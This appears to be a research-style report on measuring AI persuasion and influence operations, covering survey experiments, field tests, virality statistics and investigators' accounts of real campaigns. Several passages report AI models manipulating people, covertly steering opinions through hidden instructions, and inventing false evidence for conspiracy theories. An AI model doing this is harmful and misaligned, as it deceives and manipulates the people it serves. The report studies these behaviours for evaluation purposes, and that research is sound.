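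The researchers say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They keep the judge's settings the same within each pair of runs, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show that the judge is accurate. They recommend calibrating the judge against human labels, which would reveal errors like those in the worked example above, and repeating the simulations with other models. The simulator worked in preliminary runs with Qwen and GLM, two families of Chinese models, but the content of the campaigns may differ between models. Because Gemma served as writer, reader and judge, the reported movements could reflect its tendencies in any of those roles.

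## Measuring changes in belief and behaviour

An evaluator can also measure changes in belief directly by asking real people for their opinions before and after they read a message or talk to a model.

### The steps of a persuasion experiment

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can persuade residents that their local hospital should stay open. She asks participants to rate their agreement from 0 to 100, then randomly assigns half of them to a conversation in which the model argues for the hospital. The other half, the control group, discuss gardening with the same model. Everyone rates the statement again straight afterwards and once more four weeks later. These average ratings are invented:

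| | Before | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the hospital | 50 | 56 | 53 |
| Conversation about gardening | 50 | 51 | 51 |

The immediate effect is five points, the difference between 56 and 51. The six-point change overstates the effect since the control group also moved, perhaps because the first question made people think about the hospital. After four weeks, the effect is two points.

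Researchers often report effects on a rating scale in "percentage points", but a five-point effect doesn't mean that 5% more people support the hospital. Everyone may have moved by five points, or one person in ten may have moved by 50. The number who change sides depends on how many started near the middle.

A neutral conversation is a good control because both groups spend the same time with a chatbot, so the difference between them comes from the persuasion. If the evaluator wants to know how much more persuasive a chatbot is than a leaflet, the control group should read a leaflet.

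A researcher also has to choose whether to test single messages or conversations. In their study of prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and that the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. A result from conversations would therefore exaggerate the effect of an operation that only publishes posts.

### How many people it takes

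The number of people needed depends on how widely opinions vary. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level,

people per group = 2 × (2.8 × spread ÷ effect)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of the ratings. If it is 25 points and the evaluator wants to detect a two-point effect, she needs 2 × 35², or 2,450 people per group.

Most of that spread comes from opinions people already held. If she measures these beforehand and adjusts for them, she can multiply the number by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between people's ratings before and after.

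| Correlation between the two ratings | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No rating beforehand | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| 0.6 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| 0.8 | 882 | 1,764 |
| 0.9 | 466 | 932 |

Simply subtracting the first rating from the second works less well. When the correlation is below 0.5, it adds more noise than it removes.

Researchers used to avoid asking people the same question before and after a message, for fear that they would repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking twice with asking only afterwards in six studies and found that the two designs tended to give the same results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 Americans and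 found slightly smaller effects when people answered twice, but still recommend asking twice in most cases. If the first question shrank a two-point effect by 5%, the evaluator would need about 977 people per group instead of 882, still far fewer than the 2,450 needed when asking only once.

### Guessing the purpose and dropping out

People who answer the same question before and after hearing an argument can easily guess what the researchers hope to see, and may change their second answer to please them. A control group that has a neutral conversation doesn't solve this, because its members get no hint of which way to change their answers.

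Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months, as in the experiments with champion debaters, are hard to explain as participants trying to please researchers. That is a good argument about the part that lasted. But most of the AI's effect had disappeared by then, and the follow-up can't show how much of the lost effect was real persuasion that faded and how much was politeness. Asking about the hospital in a separate survey, among unrelated questions, would make the survey's purpose harder to guess.

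Dropout can make a model look persuasive when it isn't. Suppose the treatment and control groups each have 500 supporters of the hospital, who rate it 70, and 500 opponents, who rate it 30. The model persuades nobody, but 100 opponents in the treatment group find it annoying and quit. The average among those who remain in that group is 52.2, so the evaluator would report a 2.2-point effect. If she measured opinions beforehand, she can assume that everyone who quit kept their original opinion, which brings the average back to 50. Hackenburg and colleagues made this check in their study of prompts, where between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after assignment, and their main results held.

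### Manipulation in three countries

In experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with information cards, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Some experiments were about policy, with topics that differed by country and included a plan to replace India's farm subsidies with an annual cash payment. In the others, participants divided an imaginary sum between two invented investment funds or chose between two invented food supplements.

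The researchers counted how many people strengthened their belief or switched sides, and how many acted on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. They report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of each outcome with the AI to the odds with the cards. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 20% to 33% of people, or from 2% to about 4%, so readers also need the underlying percentages.

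Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The cards used in the health experiments may partly explain the weaker result. They presented invented reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, which made them harder for the AI to beat. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health.

In the policy experiments, an AI judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Both versions beat the cards on most measures, but neither clearly beat the other. In finance, the instructions to manipulate helped on one of four measures. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the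 model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. The model used manipulative tactics more often with AI systems playing the participants than with real people, so simulated conversations would have overstated how often it uses them on people.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or Britain in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to commit themselves or give up money. A developer that tested only Americans could therefore misjudge both belief and behaviour elsewhere. However, these comparisons measure how often people in each country changed their beliefs or acted, not how far the AI outperformed the cards there. A difference would also appear if Indian participants signed more petitions whatever they had read. The policies varied by country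 too. The results are therefore a good reason to test in each country, but they don't show that Indians are easier or harder for an AI to manipulate.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

To study deception, researchers need claims known to be false, or at least very doubtful, because a changed opinion about a policy or an investment may be reasonable. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and nearly all started close to the middle because the researchers admitted only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75.

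The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments. The fourth tested four newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
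| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When told to promote a theory, the fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Average belief fell by 14 points.

In the first two studies, GPT-4o was on average about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. But in the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

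The experiment had no neutral control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who discussed something else. This has little effect on the total gap between the two groups, which was 25.7 points in the first study, but it makes the claim that the two effects are equal less certain. If belief would have fallen by two points anyway, the model actually raised it by 15.6 points in one group and lowered it by only 10.1 in the other.

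After the final ratings, everyone whom the model had tried to convince of a theory learned that it might have used false information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that was given the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its initial level.

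This is encouraging evidence that people can give up a belief they have just acquired. But the correction came within minutes, was tailored to each person's own conversation and began with an admission of possible deception. Readers of a covert campaign rarely get a correction with any of these features. A fairer test of ordinary fact-checking would show people a general article about the theory some days later.

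### Scoring falsehood separately from belief

Costello and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's claims separately from the belief ratings. One AI system divided each conversation into separate claims, kept those specific enough to check and recorded which side each supported. Another searched the web and scored each claim from 0 for false to 100 for true. The researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

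When the ordinary GPT-4o promoted a theory, 22.8% of its supporting claims were false. Instructing the model to be accurate reduced this to 5.9%. The instruction also made the model less likely to argue for the theories, and in about 15% of conversations it didn't try to. Even when it did, its effect was only 64% as large as the ordinary version's.

Keeping the two scores separate shows that more false claims don't always lead to more false belief. Among the newer models, 88.6% of Gemini's claims for the theories were false, compared with 40.7% of Claude's, but Claude raised belief more. In the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations in the second study, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points.

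A model can mislead with accurate claims by choosing which ones to mention. Suppose a post says that deaths at a hospital rose by 20% after a new director arrived. This is true, but the hospital had taken over a neighbouring emergency department and was treating 30% more patients, so deaths per patient had fallen by about 8%. A fact-checker who looks up the number of deaths will mark the post as accurate, while its readers conclude that the hospital has become more dangerous.

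To catch this, an evaluator has to check the conclusion readers draw as well as the post's claims. She can ask one group of readers what the post implies, establish whether that is true, and then measure how many people in a new group believe it after reading the post. The hospital post would score well for accuracy but badly on this test, because it leads readers to believe something false.

### Opinions and actions

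Evaluators usually measure opinions because they are easy to collect, while an operator may care only about what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). A model tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails. Compared with a neutral conversation, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

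The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the second experiment, a prompt that told the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best of eight for changing opinions but the worst for signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a prompt that combined all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. A test of opinions could therefore miss a model's value for operations like the Internet Research Agency's rallies in Houston, which needed supporters to turn up.

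The correlation between effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 set-ups in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few set-ups, the true correlations could easily be as high as 0.5, and the earlier review of 317 studies found that messages had similar relative effects on attitudes and behaviour. It is therefore too soon to conclude that the two kinds of effect are unrelated, but an evaluator who wants to make a claim about behaviour should still measure it.

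Even a signature is a small commitment, like the donations from a £1 bonus in the experiments with canvassers. For some actions, researchers have to rely on stated intentions. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Claude and Grok raised belief by more than 20 points but increased the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by only about nine percentage points, a change that could have been due to chance. After conversations against the theories, that share fell by 23.9 percentage points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, an operation that relies on readers to spread its claims would gain less than the belief ratings suggest.

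### How long the effects last

In the study of prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after one month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the experiments with debaters, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. If the effect had kept fading at the first month's rate, almost none would have remained by then. The two studies used different models and topics, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

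How long an effect must last depends on the operation. A false report about a candidate released the day before an election needs to influence voters for only one day, so the immediate effect is what matters. A campaign to reduce trust in courts over several years would have to keep reaching the same people, so an evaluator would need to measure the effect of repeated messages.

Dropout can also skew follow-ups, because people who found the conversation memorable may be more likely to return. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, 2,782 rated their attitudes. Similar proportions of those who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a person returned, and the AI's advantage held after the researchers accounted for missing participants.

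### What ethics rules out

Participants in these experiments agree to take part, and researchers usually tell them afterwards what was false. Costello and colleagues warned people at the start that some information might be inaccurate. Akbulut and colleagues let participants believe that their donations would go to real organisations, then explained the deception in a video and made them pass a quiz about it. Researchers also choose topics where changing someone's mind does little harm, such as invented supplements.

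Unlike the audience of an influence operation, participants in the experiment are warned, paid and given a correction. The warning may reduce the measured effect by making people more sceptical than usual, but payment probably increases it by more, because it makes people read. If a post moves its readers by seven points, but only one in 20 people who scroll past it reads it and the rest absorb nothing, its average effect on everyone who sees it is 0.35 points.

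There is still a good case for accepting these limits. It would be wrong to persuade voters of a false polling date to test whether a model can do it. A controlled experiment also gives every model the same audience and amount of attention, so it can show whether a new model is more persuasive than an old one. And a model that has little effect on people paid to listen is unlikely to have more effect on an unpaid audience.

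Field tests are useful because the size of the effect can change greatly outside a survey. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and invited 4.97 million registered American voters to use it. About 4,400 enrolled, and 3,160 entered the experiment after four weeks of ordinary use. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the views of 1,422 of them on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was told to do this in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Another 632 people used the chatbot without this instruction and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

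The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about one percentage point, which could be chance, and the conversation would shift it by 21 points.

The hidden arguments rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had encountered one. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics for discussion, but 40% still never had a conversation in which basic income came up. This explains only part of the gap, because even among people who received an argument as a result of the secret instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot's remarks on basic income were also shorter in the hidden group,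 with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

Timing probably contributed too. Participants gave their opinions minutes after the open conversation, but sometimes weeks after a hidden argument, when its effect may have faded. Among people who had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14. Velez and colleagues caution against treating this comparison as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. The experiment therefore can't show how long either effect lasted.

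An evaluator therefore can't predict effects in the field by dividing other survey results by ten, because the ratio would change with a different topic, a pushier chatbot or a campaign of posts. Even this field test was unusual, because participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, and they received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Field tests are also expensive, because detecting small effects requires large samples. Without measuring opinions beforehand, an evaluator would need about 13,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. A covert test, like the one on ChangeMyView, would reach people who had no warning, but it would also give them no chance to refuse. A compromise is to recruit volunteers for a study of their reading habits, tell them that some material may try to persuade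 them, and place the test posts in an ordinary-looking feed. The evaluator can then record who stops to read as well as whose opinion changes.

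## Why the effect of a single viral message cannot be measured

In an experimental feed, the evaluator decides who sees a post, but in a real campaign its reach also depends on who passes it on. Reach was by far the largest source of uncertainty in the illustrative calculation of total uplift. An evaluator can count the views of a viral post, but she can't work out how much it changed opinion or how much AI contributed to its success. This is because a few posts get most of the views, luck partly decides which ones, and people who see a post influence people who don't.

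### Most posts go nowhere

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter (now X) from July 2011 to June 2012. A cascade is a post and all its reposts, and these posts linked to news stories, videos, pictures or petitions. On average, every ten posts led to three reposts. About one cascade in 4,000 grew to 100 people, one in 100,000 grew to 1,000, and viral hits were closer to one in a million. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goldstein, Watts and Goel, 2012) compared seven online settings, including networked games, and found very similar patterns across them.

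Large cascades also spread less like a disease than the word "viral" suggests. Goel and colleagues measured the average number of repost steps between any two people in a cascade. This average is about 2 if everyone reposts directly from one account, and long chains of reposts raise it. Even among picture and video cascades with at least 10,000 reposts, the median was below 3. The researchers conclude that a cascade's popularity depends largely on the size of its biggest single broadcast. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports a similar pattern on the Chinese platform Weibo, where promotion by celebrities and organisations with many followers contributed heavily to the largest cascades. An operation's post may therefore reach millions because one famous person repeated it, and an evaluator could learn little about the chance of that happening from an experiment with ordinary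 readers.

### An example with one hit in 20,000 posts

Suppose each post gets 100 views, except that one in 20,000 goes viral and gets five million more. The mean is 350 views (100 + 5,000,000 ÷ 20,000), although nearly every post gets 100. If AI doubles the chance of going viral to one in 10,000, the mean rises to 600.

An evaluator who publishes 1,000 posts with AI and 1,000 without it will probably miss this improvement:

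| Result of the test | Chance | Mean views with AI | Mean views without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hit in either group | 86% | 100 | 100 |
| Hit only in the AI group | 9% | 5,100 or more | 100 |
| Hit only in the other group | 4% | 100 | 5,100 or more |
| Hits in both groups | under 1% | 5,100 or more | 5,100 or more |

The true means differ by a factor of 1.7, but she will most likely see no difference. If only one group has a hit, the means she observes will differ by a factor of at least 51, and in about a third of those cases the group with the lower true mean will appear to do better.

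To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rare rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, she needs

posts per group = 2.8² ÷ (2 × (√*p*₂ − √*p*₁)²)

The formula uses square roots because the random variation in a count of rare events grows with the count, while the variation in its square root stays nearly constant. With rates of one in 20,000 and one in 10,000, the formula gives about 460,000 posts per group, which would produce roughly 23 hits without AI and 46 with it. The two groups together would need about five times as many posts as the Internet Research Agency published on Facebook and Instagram combined.

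Advertisers have a milder version of this problem. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analyses 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online advertising. In its typical retail case, customers spend an average of $7 each during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75. The advertising costs 14 cents per person and has to raise spending by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss an effect of that size 74% of the time, and one with two million would still miss it about 5% of the time.

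Advertisers usually want to know more than whether an advertisement had an effect. The median retail experiment would have to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from no return. The published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), also reports that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

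In those experiments, the standard deviation of sales was typically about ten times the mean, compared with about 100 times for views in the example of the posts. The advertisers also chose at random who would see the advertisement and knew what each customer bought afterwards. Someone studying how a viral post affected an election can do neither, because other users decide who sees the post and the ballot is secret.

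### The same songs in eight worlds

Even with enough posts to count hits reliably, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a particular hit succeeded because of its text. To find out, she would need to release the same post many times under identical conditions. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something similar with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

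They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero. The songs and the kind of people were the same in every world, so large differences between the worlds had to come from chance and from people copying each other.

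In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who could see download counts also saw the songs ranked by them, which made popularity easier to notice. In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than between groups of independent listeners. Ranking the songs strengthened both effects.

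Quality still mattered, which the researchers measured by a song's share of downloads among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The researchers argue that experts fail to predict hits because such markets don't simply add up what people already like, so no amount of knowledge about the songs or the listeners would remove the uncertainty.

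Politics can be unpredictable in the same way. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, ran two parallel-worlds experiments with 4,581 people. Early choices could determine which side of an issue each party's supporters took, so the parties sometimes swapped sides from one world to another.

### Whether luck lasts

Arnout van de Rijt has challenged the idea that luck can keep an inferior option on top. He reanalysed experiments in which participants first saw information that heavily favoured inferior options, and found that the better options gained ground in every one. He also ran a new experiment long enough for popularity to settle, and the better option eventually won each time. Similarly, in 15 of the 16 worlds in the music experiment, the ranking of songs was closer to the independent listeners' preferences in the second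 half than in the first.

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, explain when each outcome occurs, for choices between two options. They compare two quantities:

- *d* is the advantage of the better option when both are equally popular. If 55% of people would then choose it and 45% the other, *d* is 10 percentage points.
- *M* is the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it moves from slightly behind to slightly ahead. If the weaker option attracts 35% of people when just behind and 55% when just ahead, *M* is 20 points.

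If *M* is larger than *d*, the weaker option can keep its lead permanently. In this example, once it moves ahead by luck, it attracts 55% of newcomers, enough to stay ahead. This rule correctly classified most cases when the researchers reanalysed three sets of experiments, on political preferences, factual questions and matters of taste. Where *M* was smaller than *d*, the better option generally recovered.

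Van de Rijt's challenge is strong for songs and products that compete for months, but weaker for social media posts, which may not last long enough for quality to prevail. The cascades that Goel and colleagues used as illustrations lasted from under an hour to three days.

An evaluator who can't rerun a real election could rerun a simulated one, as IO Factory does with its paired runs, but simulated voters may influence one another more than real ones do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the music experiment with 13 language models, which chose among 48 new songs by title and lyrics. When the models could see earlier recommendations, their choices departed from their independent preferences about nine times as much as people's had when the songs were in random order, and four times as much when the list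 was ranked by popularity. The models also corrected early mistakes much less consistently than people did.

More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result with the ranked list. The comparison with people is also inexact, because the human participants heard real music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. But a simulated audience that reacts realistically to a single post could exaggerate how much an early lead matters, so an evaluator should separately check how strongly the audience follows the crowd.

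### How much the content explains

If luck were unimportant, someone with enough data should be able to predict which posts will spread. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried this with 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They scored their predictions with *R*², the share of the variation in cascade size that a prediction accounts for:

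*R*² = 1 − (variation left unexplained ÷ total variation)

| Information used | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Content, including how often people had reposted the same link before | well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the person posting, such as number of followers | nearly 0.2 |
| All information, including that person's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

The past success of the person posting did almost as well alone as everything combined. More than half of the variation remained unexplained.

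These results suggest that an operator with an established account has an advantage that better writing can't easily replace. They are weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the researchers used crude measures of content, such as the website, the subject area and the topic of the linked page. A current language model could process the whole post and might detect something the researchers missed.

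Because better data might help, Martin and colleagues also simulated billions of cascades in which they knew all the starting conditions. When all the content was equally infectious, this perfect knowledge gave an *R*² of about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% around a low average, *R*² fell to 0.60, even though the predictor still knew each item's exact value. Small errors in estimating infectiousness reduced it further. The figures depend on a simplified model of Twitter, but they show that a post's success can remain uncertain even to someone who knows how infectious it is.

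Readers' tastes may also be a poor guide to which messages will spread. Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025), in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, combined Spotify listening data with simulations and found that influence from others can widen the range of music people choose, so that what becomes popular no longer follows from what they liked at the start. A survey that asks people separately whether they like a post could therefore fail to predict which post will spread among them.

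### No untouched comparison group

To measure a viral post's effect on opinion, an evaluator needs to compare its audience with people who are otherwise like them but whom the post did not affect. Such people are hard to find, because those who see the post discuss it with those who don't.

Suppose a researcher shows a post to a random half of a town, and their opinions move by four points. Of the other half, 60% hear about the post from friends and move by two points, so that half moves by 1.2 points on average. The difference between the halves is 2.8 points, which understates the effect on those who saw the post by 30%. If the people who hear about it second-hand are instead annoyed and move in the opposite direction, the difference will overstate the effect.

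Once a post has gone viral, a researcher can't randomly assign who sees it. It will mostly have reached people who follow the accounts that shared it, and many of them probably agreed with it already. Lewis and Rao show how badly this can distort a comparison between people who saw a message and people who didn't. In their example, an advertisement pays for itself if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. If its viewers were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than other people, that difference would be 600 times as large as the advertisement's effect. Comparing opinion before and after the post went viral doesn't solve this, because a news event that made people share the post may also have changed their minds.

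Finding out what AI contributed is harder still, because the evaluator would need to know how a human-written version would have done from the same account, at the same moment and with the same audience. If she published both versions together, they would compete. *Do Cascades Recur?* (2016) presents a model in which later copies of highly shareable content have few people left to reach once one copy has spread through much of a network.

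### What evaluators can estimate instead

An evaluator can still learn something about reach if she studies many posts and chooses a more common outcome than a viral hit. She could publish AI-written and human-written posts from comparable accounts, in random order, and count how many pass a modest threshold. Detecting a doubling always takes enough posts for about 23 successes in the group without AI, so a lower threshold makes the test much cheaper. In this table, the first and third rates are invented, and the others come from Goel and colleagues:

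| Threshold | Chance without AI | Posts per group to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 views | 1 in 100 | 2,300 |
| Cascade of 100 people | 1 in 4,000 | 91,000 |
| Five million extra views | 1 in 20,000 | 460,000 |
| Cascade of 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million |

To draw conclusions about hits from the first row, she has to assume that AI raises the chance of a huge success by the same proportion as the chance of a modest one. That could easily be wrong, because AI might make posts more attractive to ordinary followers without making a celebrity any more likely to share them. She should also publish both kinds of post during the same weeks, because platforms change how they select what users see. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) describes a model of how posts on X grow, and limits its estimates to November 2025 to January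 2026 for this reason.

The number of attempts AI makes affordable is easier to measure, because it depends on costs and not on hits. At the prices in the earlier cost example, the money that pays for 10,000 handwritten posts would pay for about 41,000 posts written with AI and checked by a person. If each post has a one in 20,000 chance of becoming a hit,

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^(number of posts)

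The chance that at least one post succeeds rises from 39% to 87% when the operation publishes four times as many, even though the AI-written posts are no better than the others. This calculation assumes that every post has the same chance of success and that the posts succeed or fail independently. But if the operation publishes four times as much through the same accounts, followers may stop reading or the platform may remove the accounts. Near-identical posts also compete for the same audience. If the chance per post fell to a quarter, the operation would gain almost nothing.

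Early sharing decisions provide more data, because every view is a chance to share. Suppose each post or repost reaches 100 people and 0.2% of them repost it. Each post then leads directly to *R* = 0.2 reposts on average. If this continues at the same rate, and *R* is below 1,

average cascade size = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

which gives 1.25 posts. If AI doubles the sharing rate to 0.4%, the average rises to 1.67. The evaluator could detect this doubling with about 11,400 independent views per group, though she would need more in practice because views of the same post resemble each other.

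This method assumes that people share in a test as they would in their own feeds, and that later readers behave like early ones. It also treats everyone as having the same number of followers, so it leaves out the large broadcasts behind most big cascades. When *R* is close to 1, a small error in *R* causes a large error in the estimated cascade size. Raising *R* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average cascade from five posts to ten.

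Forecasting a post's final size from its early spread is a different task. *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (2013) reports over 90% accuracy in predicting from a cascade's first reposts whether it would pass a given size. But a post that does well in its first hour may have been lucky, so the forecast doesn't show what made it spread. Martin and colleagues similarly point out that forecasting a film's total takings from its opening weekend doesn't help anyone make a successful film.

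An evaluator can measure a whole campaign's effect on opinion if she assigns places instead of people. She could run an openly labelled public health campaign in 20 randomly chosen towns, leave another 20 alone, and survey all 40. The measured effect would then include the influence of conversations between neighbours. If the towns' average opinions have a standard deviation of two points, she has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 × 2 × √(2 ÷ 20), or about 1.8 points. Surveying more people in each town would help only a little, as with extra messages from the same operators.

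A researcher who compares towns that receive a campaign with 20 towns that don't has to assume that the campaign barely reaches those 20, which would be false if a message went viral. She could instead use the same towns throughout and randomly switch the campaign on or off each week, but then its effects would have to fade before the next week begins. Either design measures the average effect of many messages. To estimate AI's contribution, she would need to compare towns that receive an AI-assisted campaign with towns that receive one written without AI on the same budget.

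### Operations that don't need a hit

A reasonable objection is that influence operations seldom depend on one viral message. Many publish steadily to people who already follow them. *Cascades* (2017) found that most tweets are never reshared, but that these tweets still make up a significant part of what an average user reads. For such an operation, the posts that get the usual 100 views may matter more than the rare one that gets five million, and an evaluator can study them with the methods in earlier sections.

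Very large operations also depend less on luck. If the Internet Research Agency's 10.4 million tweets had followed the pattern in the example, about 520 would have been hits, and total views would probably have stayed within about 6% of the expected number, so a doubling of the hit rate would have been obvious. This assumes that hits are independent, which they would not be if a few large accounts produced many of them.

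The objection is much weaker for a small operation with no established audience. If it publishes 10,000 posts, it has a 61% chance of getting no hits, which would leave it with about a million views in total. A single hit would raise that total to six million. It could also move the operation up the Breakout Scale, which investigators use to rank operations by how far their material has spread. If the operation had adopted AI the month before, an observer might credit the model with a sixfold increase in reach that came from one lucky post.

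## What real operations reveal about AI's contribution

Real operations involve working propagandists and audiences that don't know they are targets, a combination that experiments can't reproduce. Investigators at AI developers, social media companies and research firms have described dozens of operations that used language models, most of which reached few people. That is hard to reconcile with experiments in which chatbots out-persuade champion debaters. Researchers disagree about whether AI contributes little in practice or contributes in ways that investigators miss.

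### What investigators can observe

A social media company can see an operation's accounts, its posts and the public's response, while an AI developer sees the prompts and drafts, and often the operators' paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one set of accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms, and used it to tidy lists of usernames and polish work reports.

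Each AI company sees only how an operation uses its own tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that also used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. A count of requests to OpenAI's models would therefore understate how much the operation relied on AI.

Public numbers can also mislead. In another operation, OpenAI found an X account called Focus Lens News with 17,000 followers. Someone had created it in 2014 under a different name, posted for three days and then stopped until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of a hijacked account, so many of the followers may have followed the original account ten years earlier, or may not have been real people.

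Nobody can directly observe what readers came to believe, how many operations went undetected, or how a campaign would have gone without AI. A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes unusually close to showing the last of these. ChatGPT refused to help plan an operation, and later status reports suggest that the operation went ahead anyway. The model was evidently not essential to an organisation with hundreds of staff, though without its help the plan may have taken longer or turned out worse.

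### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories are based largely on "breakouts", when material spreads from the community where operators planted it to a new audience.

| Category | Evidence of spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout |
| 2 | Several platforms without a breakout, or one platform with a breakout |
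| 3 | Several platforms, with breakouts on more than one |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the material |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person amplifies it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Investigators can apply the scale using only evidence that outsiders can collect, and with it they avoid treating a large number of posts as success. None of the five operations that OpenAI described in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The campaign around the International Burke Institute reached the low end of Category 3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes its reach as modest but its infrastructure as notable. That infrastructure included a sovereignty index and a list of experts who had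 never heard of the institute.

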